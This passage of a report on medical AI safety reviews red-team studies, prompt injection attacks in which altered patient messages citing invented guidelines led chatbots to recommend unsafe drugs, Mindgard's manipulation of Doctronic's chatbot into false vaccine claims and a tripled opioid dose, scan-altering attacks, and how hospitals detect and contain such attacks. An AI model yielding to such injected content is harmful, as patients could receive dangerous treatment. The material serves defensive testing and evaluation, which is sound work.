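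Pan and colleagues argue that even unrealistic alterations are useful because they reveal whether a model understands the medicine or has memorised the answers. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 11 of 33 robustness studies used realistic clinical scenarios throughout, and classed DAS as unrealistic because it intentionally misrepresents information. That is a good objection if a hospital wants to predict errors in ordinary use, but a weaker one if it wants to test for deliberate manipulation, since attackers misrepresent information too.

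Adversarial tests are more useful when they use attacks that somebody could carry out and benefit from. Nobody gains much by reversing an exam question, but somebody could benefit from adding a sentence to a referral letter saying that a senior doctor prefers another treatment. A prompt injection filter might miss this sentence because it contains no instruction to the model. DAS counts any resulting change of answer as bias, although a careful doctor might also reconsider after reading the letter.

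In the privacy tests, adding an instruction to follow privacy law reduced the failure rate from 86% to 67%, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it alone. The judge agreed with doctors on 93% of a sample of 200 answers.

The judge for false information was less accurate. It caught about 83% of the bad answers in a test set but also flagged about 21% of the good ones. A standard correction estimates the true failure rate, p, from the share of answers that the judge flags, q:

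p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Se is the judge's sensitivity to bad answers, and Sp is the share of good answers that it passes. The preprint's separate averages for commercial and open models imply that q was about 67%, so

p = (0.67 + 0.79 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.79 − 1) ≈ 74%

This probably explains why the headline figure is higher than either average. That figure is still a rate for unusually hard prompts, because Pan and colleagues kept only those from the Stanford workshop that had reliably produced false answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

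### High averages and complete failures

Models are easier to compare when they are all tested on the same fixed set of scenarios. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 scenarios in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026). Three clinicians wrote the scenarios, which covered areas such as medical errors, privacy and ethics. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for a model called X-BAI.

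Three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and CALM v3, scored zero on at least one scenario. Claude Opus 4.1 still had the third-highest average, 0.973, and the spread of its scores implies that it had at most three zeros. One zero among 690 scenarios lowers an average by only about 0.0014, so a complete failure is almost impossible to detect from the average.

A failure this rare may be acceptable if it only happens by accident and doctors check the answers. But an attacker who finds the failure can use it repeatedly, so Feier and colleagues have a good case for reporting the worst results alongside the average.

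The ranking warrants caution. All nine authors work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, and the paper doesn't identify the developer of X-BAI, which ranked first. GPT-5, which ranked second, also graded the answers. People reviewed about 10% of the answers, including all those in high-risk scenarios, and found that GPT-5 sometimes gave too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out an urgent safety step. The paper also doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.887).

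Fixed tests lose value if developers train their models on the questions. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a set of about 10,000 adversarial medical questions in Chinese, which its developers built to make their own model more robust, so the set can't provide an independent test of that model. DAS generates new questions, but developers could still train against its six tools, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Any set of questions can also miss a fault confined to a few topics, such as the false facts in a poisoned language model.

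A hospital could combine the three designs. Its staff could look for unexpected failures, a program could generate variations of them, and the hospital could keep the resulting questions private and rerun them after each update.

### Prompt injection in simulated consultations

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) manipulated chatbots into giving dangerous medical advice in a South Korean study published in December 2025, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They wrote 12 scenarios, including a patient with high blood pressure, one with a severe cough and a pregnant woman with nausea. Depending on the scenario, the attack aimed to make the model recommend red ginseng, an opioid or another unsuitable drug.

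Each conversation had six turns. In the attacked conversations, a program altered the patient's third message before it reached the model. Some alterations used the patient's own details to make the treatment seem suitable, while others cited invented research or guidelines. The researchers ran every scenario on each model three times with the attack and three times without it, for 216 conversations in all. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

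| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Unsafe advice still present at the sixth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, 102 of 108 attacks succeeded (94.4%), while four of the 108 conversations without an attack produced unsafe advice. This control group makes the result much more convincing because it shows that the models could handle the same scenarios without an attack. However, the 36 attacks on each model come from only 12 scenarios, so they provide less information than 36 attacks from separate scenarios would.

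The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most harmful scenarios, but the scenario list implies that the correct rate is 93.3% and that Lee and colleagues swapped it with the rate for the next level of harm. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion.

In October 2025, the team tested three larger models on a single scenario, an attempt to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack succeeded in five of five conversations with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The attack can therefore work on larger models, but five successes in five attempts would be unsurprising even if the true success rate were only 60 or 70%.

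The second experiment assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message. An attacker with that much control might also be able to alter the answer on the patient's screen. Making the model more resistant would not prevent that, so the hospital would also have to protect the connection between the patient and the model.

Some public accounts made the findings sound worse than they were. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that the unsafe advice persisted in more than 80% of cases for all three small models, but the figure for Claude 3 Haiku was 39%. OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice*, an automatically generated database entry, classes the study as an incident that harmed people's health, although no patients took part.

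### Which versions the researchers tested

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access (late 2023); GPT-4o (September 2024) |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o (August 2024); o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini; Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro previews; DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (March and May 2025); Gemma-3-27B; MedGemma-27B; HuatuoGPT-o1-70B; QwQ-32B; Qwen3-32B; Llama 4 Scout |
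| Feier and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B and 120B; Claude Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro; X-BAI; CALM v2 and v3 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite, Claude 3 Haiku; then GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet |

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* compares seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, and reports that all were vulnerable when testers asked for medical disinformation. The leading models of late 2026 don't yet seem to have any published medical red-team results. Those models may resist the old attacks better, but a hospital can't assume so without testing them.

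Results for the same model also vary widely with the test. GPT-4o gave inappropriate answers to about 20% of the Stanford prompts, but its average score on the 690 scenarios was 0.948. DAS reports failure rates above 47% for even the most robust models. A hospital can compare versions on the same test, but it can't judge how safe a model is from a single failure rate.

### From a bad answer to a harmed patient

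All these exercises show that a model can give dangerous advice under certain conditions. Whether the advice reaches a patient depends on the rest of the system. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that a deployed model interacts with users, other systems and outside data in real time, and recommends several layers of protection.

The models in these tests couldn't look up patient records or order drugs. An assistant with permission to do both could act on a misleading referral letter and order thalidomide before anyone checked.

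Clinician review could prevent some of the harm. A pharmacist would probably refuse to give thalidomide to a pregnant woman, but might not notice a recommendation for ginseng. The South Korean simulations had no clinicians, so they don't measure how often review would help.

Logging affects whether the hospital can discover the attack. The researchers knew which messages they had altered, but hospital staff might not. If malicious code changed a message in the patient's browser, the hospital's log might contain only the altered version, and staff could easily think the patient had written it.

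A monitor that flags unsafe advice would help protect patients even if it couldn't identify the cause. Suppose it caught every unsafe recommendation, and one conversation in 1,000 was under attack. At the rates in the South Korean study, the other 999 conversations would produce about 37 unsafe recommendations, so only about one flag in 40 would come from an attack. Ordinary errors would probably be less common in practice, since the study used risky scenarios, but staff would still need to investigate the flags to find the attack.

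They would also need to stop the model, find the other affected patients and correct the advice. None of these exercises measured how long that would take.

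## Adversarial tests of whole clinical systems

A hospital has to test its staff and software together to find out how quickly the staff would notice and stop an attack. Published tests of this kind are rare. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red-teamers concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the systems around them.

### The argument for testing systems

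Red teaming began with war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and security specialists later borrowed the idea to test computer networks, buildings and staff. Majumdar and colleagues see red teaming as a critical thinking exercise in which a team asks what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. They think AI companies have narrowed it to attacking a finished model.

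They propose red teaming at two levels. At the micro level, it tests the model and resembles the exercises in the previous section. At the macro level, it covers the whole system over its lifetime, which they divide into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

For a chest X-ray tool like the one in Mainz, a macro-level team might begin by asking whether the radiologists need AI at all. During design, it would ask whether a pre-filled template makes radiologists rely too much on the tool. Before deployment, it would rehearse a failed update. During use, it would check whether staff had started ignoring the monitor because of false alarms. At retirement, it would look for other software that still depended on the tool's results.

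Findings at one level should guide work at the other. If the model testers discover that a certain kind of image causes the model to make errors, the macro-level team can check whether the router would let such an image through.

The criticism fits the medical evidence well, since most published exercises test a chatbot on its own. But Majumdar and colleagues report no experiment in their position paper, and their macro level is so broad that it includes much of what hospitals already call risk management. They don't explain how to score a system or decide whether it has passed. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, partly because AI models are probabilistic. The same attack may make a model fail once in twenty attempts rather than every time.

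Tests of whole systems are also harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that moving from a model to a system adds many more sources of variance. If a radiologist misses an altered scan at three in the morning, one case isn't enough to tell whether the alteration, the AI's answer or the late hour caused the miss.

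### How model-level and system-level tests compare

| | Model-level test | System-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model with its data sources, routing, permissions, display, users, monitoring and fallback procedures |
| Assumed access | Testers can send the model any input, and sometimes inspect its internal workings | Testers start with the access of a particular attacker, such as a patient, a supplier or an employee |
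| Testers | AI specialists and clinicians | The same people, plus security staff, software suppliers and the department that uses the tool |
| Measure of success | Share of test inputs that lead to a wrong or unsafe output | Share of attacks that would change a patient's care, and how soon staff detect and contain them |
| Who can fix a failure | Usually the model's developer | Often the hospital, for example by changing a routing rule or removing a permission |

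The results depend heavily on how much access the attacker is assumed to have. An attack that needs a copy of the model may be realistic for a supplier's employee but impossible for a patient. A system-level test can also find attacks that need no technical skill, such as changing a tag so that a scan never reaches the AI.

Testing the parts separately and multiplying the results can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose altered scans fool a model 90% of the time, and radiologists who read the same scans without AI overlook the disease in 10% of them. Multiplying the two suggests that both would miss the disease in 9% of cases. But the radiologists may be more willing to accept a scan as normal after the AI has called it normal. The correct calculation is

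P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(radiologist misses | model misses)

If radiologists miss the disease in 30% of the cases where they see the AI's wrong answer, the result is 27%, three times the first estimate. A hospital can measure this rate only by testing the radiologists and the AI together.

Model-level tests are still necessary because a program can run thousands of cases after every update, whereas a hospital might manage a few dozen system-level cases a year. Model-level results also help explain failures in system-level tests.

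### The 2019 test with altered CT scans

Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues combined parts of both approaches in *CT-GAN* (2019). With a hospital's permission, they showed that an intruder could intercept and alter CT scans on its working network. They also used AI to add signs of lung cancer to some scans and remove them from others, then gave altered scans to three radiologists and an AI screening tool. The radiologists accepted most of the fakes as genuine and still misjudged many after learning that some scans were fake. The alterations also fooled the screening tool.

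The network test made the fakes much more worrying, because an altered scan does no harm unless somebody can get it in front of a doctor. But the radiologists read the scans in a separate experiment, outside the hospital's ordinary work, so the study couldn't measure how long a false diagnosis would have lasted in practice. A patient with a fake tumour would usually have more tests before surgery, which might expose the mistake, but a patient whose real tumour had been erased from the scan might have no more tests for months.

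No published test since then seems to have followed an altered scan through a working hospital and timed the staff's response. Comparable tests of AI assistants with access to real patient records are also hard to find.

### Planning a test of an imaging tool

A hospital could fill this gap with a fairly modest exercise on its chest X-ray tool.

Before the exercise, managers, radiologists, security staff and suppliers would agree in writing which systems the testers may touch and which attackers they will imitate. Only a small control group would know the dates, because staff who expect fake scans on a given day will look harder than usual. Other staff would know only that the hospital runs such tests. The testers would never alter a real patient's image or record, and a clinician with no other role in the exercise could stop it at any time, for example if the emergency department became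 too busy.

The team would then map the system's trust boundaries, which are the points where one part of a system accepts data or commands that somebody else controls. On the Mainz route, the archive accepts images from the scanner, the AI accepts images from the archive, and the reporting program accepts findings from the AI. Less obvious boundaries include the manufacturer's updates and the scans that patients bring from other hospitals. For each boundary, the team would write down who could change the data, what the receiving software checks and what record remains. A boundary with no checks and no records is a good place to start testing.

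Testers can attack a separate copy of the system or send synthetic patients, with invented identities and scans prepared for the test, through the live one. On a copy, they can try destructive attacks without risk to anyone, but they learn little about how a busy department would respond. Synthetic patients go through the department's ordinary work, so testers can see how it responds. The hospital could run most of the attacks on the copy and use a few synthetic patients to test the response.

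Synthetic patients need their own safeguards. Their records must not lead to bills or enter model training data. If a radiologist phones the ward about a collapsed lung in an invented patient, a member of the control group should answer, so that no nurse leaves real patients to look for the invented one. Reading twenty synthetic X-rays would take a radiologist about 22 minutes at the speed Jorg and colleagues measured in Mainz, which is an acceptable amount of time to take from other work.

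The tests themselves would cover each part of the route:

| Part | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Submit an altered synthetic scan as if it came from another hospital | Whether the archive accepts it without checking its origin |
| Routing | Give a synthetic X-ray the wrong body-part tag | Whether anyone notices that the AI returned no result |
| Model | Run altered and unaltered versions of the same scans through the copy | How often the alteration changes the AI's answer |
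| Display | Show one synthetic patient's result beside another's scan | Whether the software or the radiologist notices the mismatch |
| Clinician response | Add a synthetic scan with a wrong AI result to the reading list | Whether the radiologist corrects the result and reports the problem |

Observers would record when each attack began and when a person or monitor raised an alarm. If nobody had noticed the attack by an agreed time, the control group would tell the staff that the tool was under attack, so that the second half of the exercise could still be tested.

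The staff would then have to switch off the AI, warn their colleagues, find the affected patients and keep reading scans. Majumdar and colleagues point out that procedures designed for ordinary IT failures may not be enough, because distinguishing an attack on the AI from a fault can require a specialist. The hospital also needs enough staff to work without the tool. At Mainz's reporting speeds, 300 reports would take 5.6 hours with the pre-filled template and 7.2 without it, so a department that had cut its staffing after buying the AI might struggle.

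Afterwards, the team would remove the synthetic records, tell the staff what had happened and avoid blaming individuals. Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each problem until somebody has fixed it and checked that the fix causes no new problems. In a hospital, that means repeating the attack and rerunning a set of ordinary cases.

### Measuring detection and containment

Three numbers would summarise how well the hospital responded:

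Detection rate = attacks detected / attacks carried out

Time to detection = t_d − t₀

Time to containment = t_c − t₀

Here t₀ is when the attack first affects the system, and t_d is when an alarm or a person's report first leads somebody to investigate. Containment, at t_c, means that the attack can't affect any more patients and the hospital has identified those it already affected. Some security teams measure the time to containment from detection instead, so a hospital should state which starting point it uses.

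The testing team has to decide in advance what counts as detecting an attack. A radiologist who corrects a wrong AI result has protected the patient, but if she takes the result for an ordinary error, the attack can continue. It makes sense to count corrected results and reported attacks separately.

Containing an attack quickly can matter more than detecting it quickly. Suppose an attack corrupts every result from the invented hospital's tool, which reads 4,000 scans a month. If staff detect the attack after two days and contain it three days later, it will affect about 270 scans before detection and another 400 before containment. The hospital would benefit more from making the tool easier to switch off than from buying a faster monitor.

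These numbers need careful reporting because the exercise is small. A hospital that detected all ten attacks could still have a true detection rate of only 74%, because at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of detecting ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten versions of the same alteration would provide even less evidence. Undetected attacks also distort the average time to detection. If staff detect six attacks in an average of three hours and miss the other four for the whole exercise, the three-hour average covers only the six they detected.

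The hospital should count false alarms over a comparable period without attacks. A monitor that raises an alarm every hour would detect every attack within an hour, but staff would stop responding to it.

A short exercise can't fairly test a control chart against a slow attack. The charts in the invented hospital took between 19 and 39 months on average to detect interference with two patients a month, so two weeks without an alarm would mean very little. The hospital could instead copy several years of stored records, alter a few results in each month, and run the charts on the altered copy.

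### What researchers found in Doctronic's chatbot

A test also has to examine the right system. A 2026 dispute in Utah was largely about whether security researchers had done so.

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a telehealth clinic and develops medical AI. Utah allowed it to pilot a system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, with plans to let the AI approve most renewals without a doctor. In January, soon after the pilot began, the British security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot.

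According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the researchers got the chatbot to spread false claims about vaccines, triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin and describe methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment. They said they reported the flaws to Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. They wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and the company closed the ticket again two days later. This exchange supports Majumdar and colleagues' recommendation of a standard process for reporting flaws in AI.

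Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says the Utah system is "structurally different". According to him, it takes the patient's medications from records rather than from the conversation, and can only renew medications already prescribed. He says a chatbot's promise to raise a dose doesn't change the software that controls prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says Mindgard's findings don't reflect the system in the pilot.

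The pilot does have strict limits. The table lists these limits as the company and the state describe them, along with the questions an outsider would still have.

| Limit | What it should prevent | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of about 190 drugs, with no controlled substances or injectables | Prescriptions for OxyContin or methamphetamine | Whether the software applies the list in every case |
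| Renewals only, with no change to treatment | New drugs and higher doses | Whether the AI would renew a drug that the patient should stop taking |
| Checks against outside databases | Invented prescriptions and known drug interactions | What happens when a record is missing or out of date |
| Automatic referral of complex or conflicting cases to a doctor | Renewals in doubtful cases | Whether a manipulated conversation would still look doubtful |
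| A doctor's review of every renewal in the first phase | Unsafe renewals that the doctor recognises | How many the doctor would recognise |

(*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the number of drugs as 192.)

### Why neither side's evidence settles the question

Mindgard showed that Doctronic's public chatbot could produce dangerous text. It did not obtain a prescription, and its most alarming examples involve drugs that the pilot excludes. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that his company could not tell whether Doctronic ran a separate version of the chatbot. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits from publicity about weaknesses.

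Doctronic's explanation is plausible. If separate software enforces the drug list and the chatbot cannot edit it, no conversation can add OxyContin to the list. But this description of the design comes from the company that sells it. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic does its own adversarial testing, though no results for the Utah system seem to be public. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) calls the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive.

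The limits also allow less spectacular attacks. A person might manipulate the system to avoid a blood test, for example, or to harm somebody whose account they can use. Pavelle doubts that there is a large black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs on the list, and he is probably right, but these attacks don't depend on resale. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. Those proposals concern ordinary safety, but they show that a drug with no resale value can still be dangerous.

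False answers about bleeding would mislead a human doctor too, especially over the phone. But the doctor might have the patient's full medical record, which might show that a hospital had stopped the drug last week or that the patient's kidneys were failing. The memo discusses the risk of relying on dispensing records, which list the drugs that pharmacies have supplied. With less information from outside the conversation, the system has fewer ways to discover that a patient's answers are false.

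The state decided to encourage, but not require, access to full records. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions without such records, and that a strict requirement would exclude patients who have no regular doctor. This argument about access to care is reasonable, but the memo also concedes that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

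The pilot's early results provide little evidence about how well the system resists manipulation. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that, before the pilot began, Doctronic told the state its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Planning urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and the company reviewed the cases itself.

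TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, there were about 65 recommended renewals that the doctors didn't want to approve yet and 87 referrals they thought unnecessary.

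These figures suggest that the AI is fairly cautious with ordinary patients, but the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's slide presentation *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

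High agreement could even result from a successful attack. The doctors judged each renewal from information that the AI had gathered. If a manipulated conversation left out a symptom, the renewal would look safe and the doctor would probably agree with it. As a check on the AI, the pre-filled reports in Mainz have the same weakness.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page about the pilot, acknowledges that the red-team report found potential vulnerabilities. It concludes that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to "typical users", a group that doesn't include attackers. It also says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, but doctors were approving every renewal during that time.

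### What happens when doctors stop checking every renewal

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, so the pilot already meets the standard of care.

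That is a good answer for the first phase. In the second phase, doctors will review each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, they will review only a random sample, which The Next Web reports will be between 5% and 10% of renewals.

If doctors review a random share s of renewals, the chance that they see at least one of k improper ones is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If doctors review a random 10% of renewals, a single improper one has a 90% chance of escaping review. There would have to be seven improper renewals for the doctors to have a better than even chance of seeing at least one, or 14 with a 5% sample. They would still have to recognise that something was wrong. Random sampling is a sensible way to measure the AI's usual error rate, but it offers little protection against someone who needs only one improper prescription.

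The reports disagree about how soon the first phase could end. Becker's Hospital Review says doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* refers to the first 250 patients. The state's letter gives no number and says the system must first show consistent safety. None of the three sources lists an adversarial test among the conditions.

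### What a test of the Utah pilot would have to show

Independent testers would need access to the prescribing system itself, or to a copy that the state has confirmed uses the same software, drug list and checks. Outside evaluators often can't get such access on their own. NPR describes an imbalance of power between them and AI companies, and possible conflicts of interest. Utah is in a stronger position than Mindgard was, because it can change or cancel the pilot.

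The testers could invent patients with prescription histories and connect the system to a dummy pharmacy that receives prescriptions but dispenses nothing. An attack would count as successful if an inappropriate renewal reached that pharmacy. They should also record the chatbot's replies, but only to help explain the result.

Each invented patient would take a drug on the list and have a clear reason not to renew it without a doctor. The testers would make one honest request and one deceptive request for each patient. If the AI approved the honest request, it would have a safety problem unrelated to manipulation. Giving the same deceptive requests to telehealth doctors would show whether the AI was easier to fool than the people it might replace.

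Testers would also need a baseline for referrals to a doctor. The AI refers about 28% of ordinary requests, so if it referred 28 of 100 deceptive requests, it might not have detected any of them. The testers should therefore include similar patients who have no reason to be refused, and check whether the AI refers the deceptive requests more often than theirs.

Results should be reported separately for the AI's decision and the doctor's review. A doctor who stops every bad renewal makes the first phase safe, but that can't justify removing the doctor. The AI and its automatic checks would have to stop the attacks without a doctor's help before the state could rely on them in the third phase.

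Even if 300 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the system would also need to limit repeated attempts. The testers should know how the safeguards work, because an informed attacker might find a weakness that 300 naive attempts would miss.

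Doctronic says it has a "guardian", a separate AI layer that monitors conversations for risky behaviour and can intervene. The test should measure how many attacks this layer detects and how many honest patients it interrupts. After an alarm, staff would have to search for similar requests and cancel the prescription before the patient collected it. They would also need another way to renew prescriptions for everyone else, because switching off the system could leave patients without medicines they need.

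Time to containment is especially important here because the state hopes the AI will renew prescriptions in minutes. A review a week later might come after the patient had taken several doses. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes another Utah pilot, run by Nolla Health, in which doctors will first review each prescription in advance, then switch to weekly reviews and later to monthly spot checks. That schedule may be adequate for acne creams, but it would be far too slow for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

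If an inappropriate renewal reached the dummy pharmacy, Mindgard's warning would apply to the prescribing system as well as the public chatbot. If the outside checks stopped every attempt while the chatbot still produced dangerous text, Pavelle's distinction would hold for the attacks the testers tried.

Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but had removed two drugs from the list by November 2026, according to HealthDay. The state has also brought in outside evaluators for its healthcare AI programme (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These evaluators would be well placed to run this test if the state gave them access to the prescribing system and let them publish the results.

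## What hospitals found when they monitored

In experiments on monitors, researchers create the fault, but hospital records show what happens when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Published accounts from hospitals are rare and often mix events that staff observed with recommended procedures. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, criticises the field for citing studies of very different designs as if they supported the same claims. For example, Luis and colleagues ran FAMOS on old X-rays, so their results belong with the experiments.

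### Two tools that stopped receiving images

The fullest account comes from the Mayo Clinic. Its radiology team has released 17 of its own algorithms since 2019 and began monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024. Before that, according to Cook and colleagues, the team often heard about missing results from radiologists who needed them to finish a report.

Software now emails IT staff every day about technical failures and high memory use, and anyone who sees a wrong result can open a support ticket. Every week, the team checks how often each algorithm ran and failed, and whether the patients or scanner settings have changed. An alert goes off when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm in detail and asks its users for feedback.

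The weekly counts revealed two tools that had stopped running. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped receiving images after a series description changed. Support staff ran it by hand on request until the team corrected the routing rules. The other outlines organs for planning prostate radiotherapy. Its images still had the right descriptions, but a change in the technical architecture stopped them from reaching it. The clinic retired this tool because it already had another model for the job.

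Counting each tool's runs separately was important. The published averages add up to about 10,400 runs a week, and one body-composition tool accounts for 78% of them. The nerve-fibre tool averages 29, so losing it would have lowered the total by only 0.3%. Counts work less well for the three least-used tools, which run three or four times a week. If scans arrive at random, a tool that averages three runs a week will have none in about 5% of weeks even when nothing is wrong.

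A tool can also run without anybody using the result. At a 2026 radiology congress, the consultant Sergey Morozov said that AI results sometimes arrive after the radiologist has finalised the report, according to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*. For four of its tools, Mayo therefore also counts how often radiologists accept an output, reject it or send it back for correction. One week, this count was far too high for the body-composition tool. A new user who wanted kidney-stone results had been responding to the body-composition results by mistake. Such responses can put information into the patient's record. The team explained the problem to the user and improved its training material.

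### A rising failure rate behind a steady average

Mayo took much longer to explain its third fault, which crashed a tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain. Specialists normally correct the tool's outline before making a 3D model. When the tool crashed, they had to draw the outline from scratch, and the median turnaround was 44 minutes instead of 19. This comparison may exaggerate the tool's benefit, because the scans that made it crash were unusually large and may also have taken people longer to outline.

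The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. Specialists often reported the crashes, but each case looked different, and the team couldn't find the cause from individual tickets. At the annual review, the team compared successful and failed runs and found that many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners. The tool was failing on large images and thin slices; the scanners themselves weren't the cause, since some of their scans worked.

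The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This saved time immediately, because the tool had often run for more than an hour on a large scan before failing, longer than a specialist needed to do the work by hand. The team also developed a new model for the new scanners.

All these faults involved missing outputs, crashes or a user's mistake. Cook and colleagues describe no case in which monitoring showed that a tool had become less accurate while still running normally. Such a decline would be difficult to detect in most of the 17 tools. The team keeps the corrected outlines for three tools, so it can measure how much correction they needed. For nine others, staff review the outputs but the system doesn't formally record their judgements.

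### Doctors' ratings in Montreal

PACS-AI is a free platform that hospitals can use to run imaging models on their own computers. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe installations at six Canadian hospitals, but their figures on routine use come from the Montreal Heart Institute. Three models there analyse angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries.

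Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform started 607 jobs for these models and completed 515 (84.8%). In all 92 failures, the examination contained no images of the type the model needed, so the platform rejected the job before the model ran. This is better than running a model on the wrong images, and the platform shows the reason for the rejection on the worklist, so a missing result doesn't look like a normal one.

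Doctors can also rate each result. Over 13 weeks, they gave 638 ratings, of which 498 (78.1%) were positive. The negative ratings included 41 for a missed finding, 33 for a disputed measurement and 19 for the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. The ratings cover every model on the platform, including some that were still running silently, so the 78.1% doesn't describe the angiogram models alone.

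It isn't an accuracy rate either, because doctors rated only 14.9% of the reports and, as Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge, looked at flagged and disputed cases more often than others. The percentages imply about 4,280 reports in total. The true objection rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if doctors would have approved every unrated report, to 88%, if they would have objected to every one. It is probably much closer to 3%, but the ratings alone can't establish that.

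The platform also tracks the weekly approval rate and flags it for review when it falls below a chosen limit. With about 49 ratings a week, chance alone would often move the rate by six percentage points. One extra negative rating would lower it by only two points, so the hospital would learn more by reading each complaint about a missed finding than by watching the rate.

The team also noticed that versions of PyTorch, a library for running AI models, processed images differently and so gave inconsistent results. Because of this, the team now sends each model out with ten benchmark examinations, and a hospital must reproduce the expected answers before using the model. The ten will include at least one affected case 89% of the time if a fault affects one examination in five, but less than 10% of the time if it affects one in 100.

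Kadoury and colleagues also describe the platform's tools for detecting drift, recalculating performance for each group of patients and returning to an earlier model version. They report no case in which a drift alarm or a return to an earlier version protected patients.

### Notes at UCSF, and plans at Stanford and Unilabs

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) monitors AI scribes, which write up consultations, through a programme called IMPACC. Its director, Jinoos Yazdany, described the programme in slides that the US National Academies published together with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*. In one case she describes, a doctor had decided to stop a patient's tacrolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

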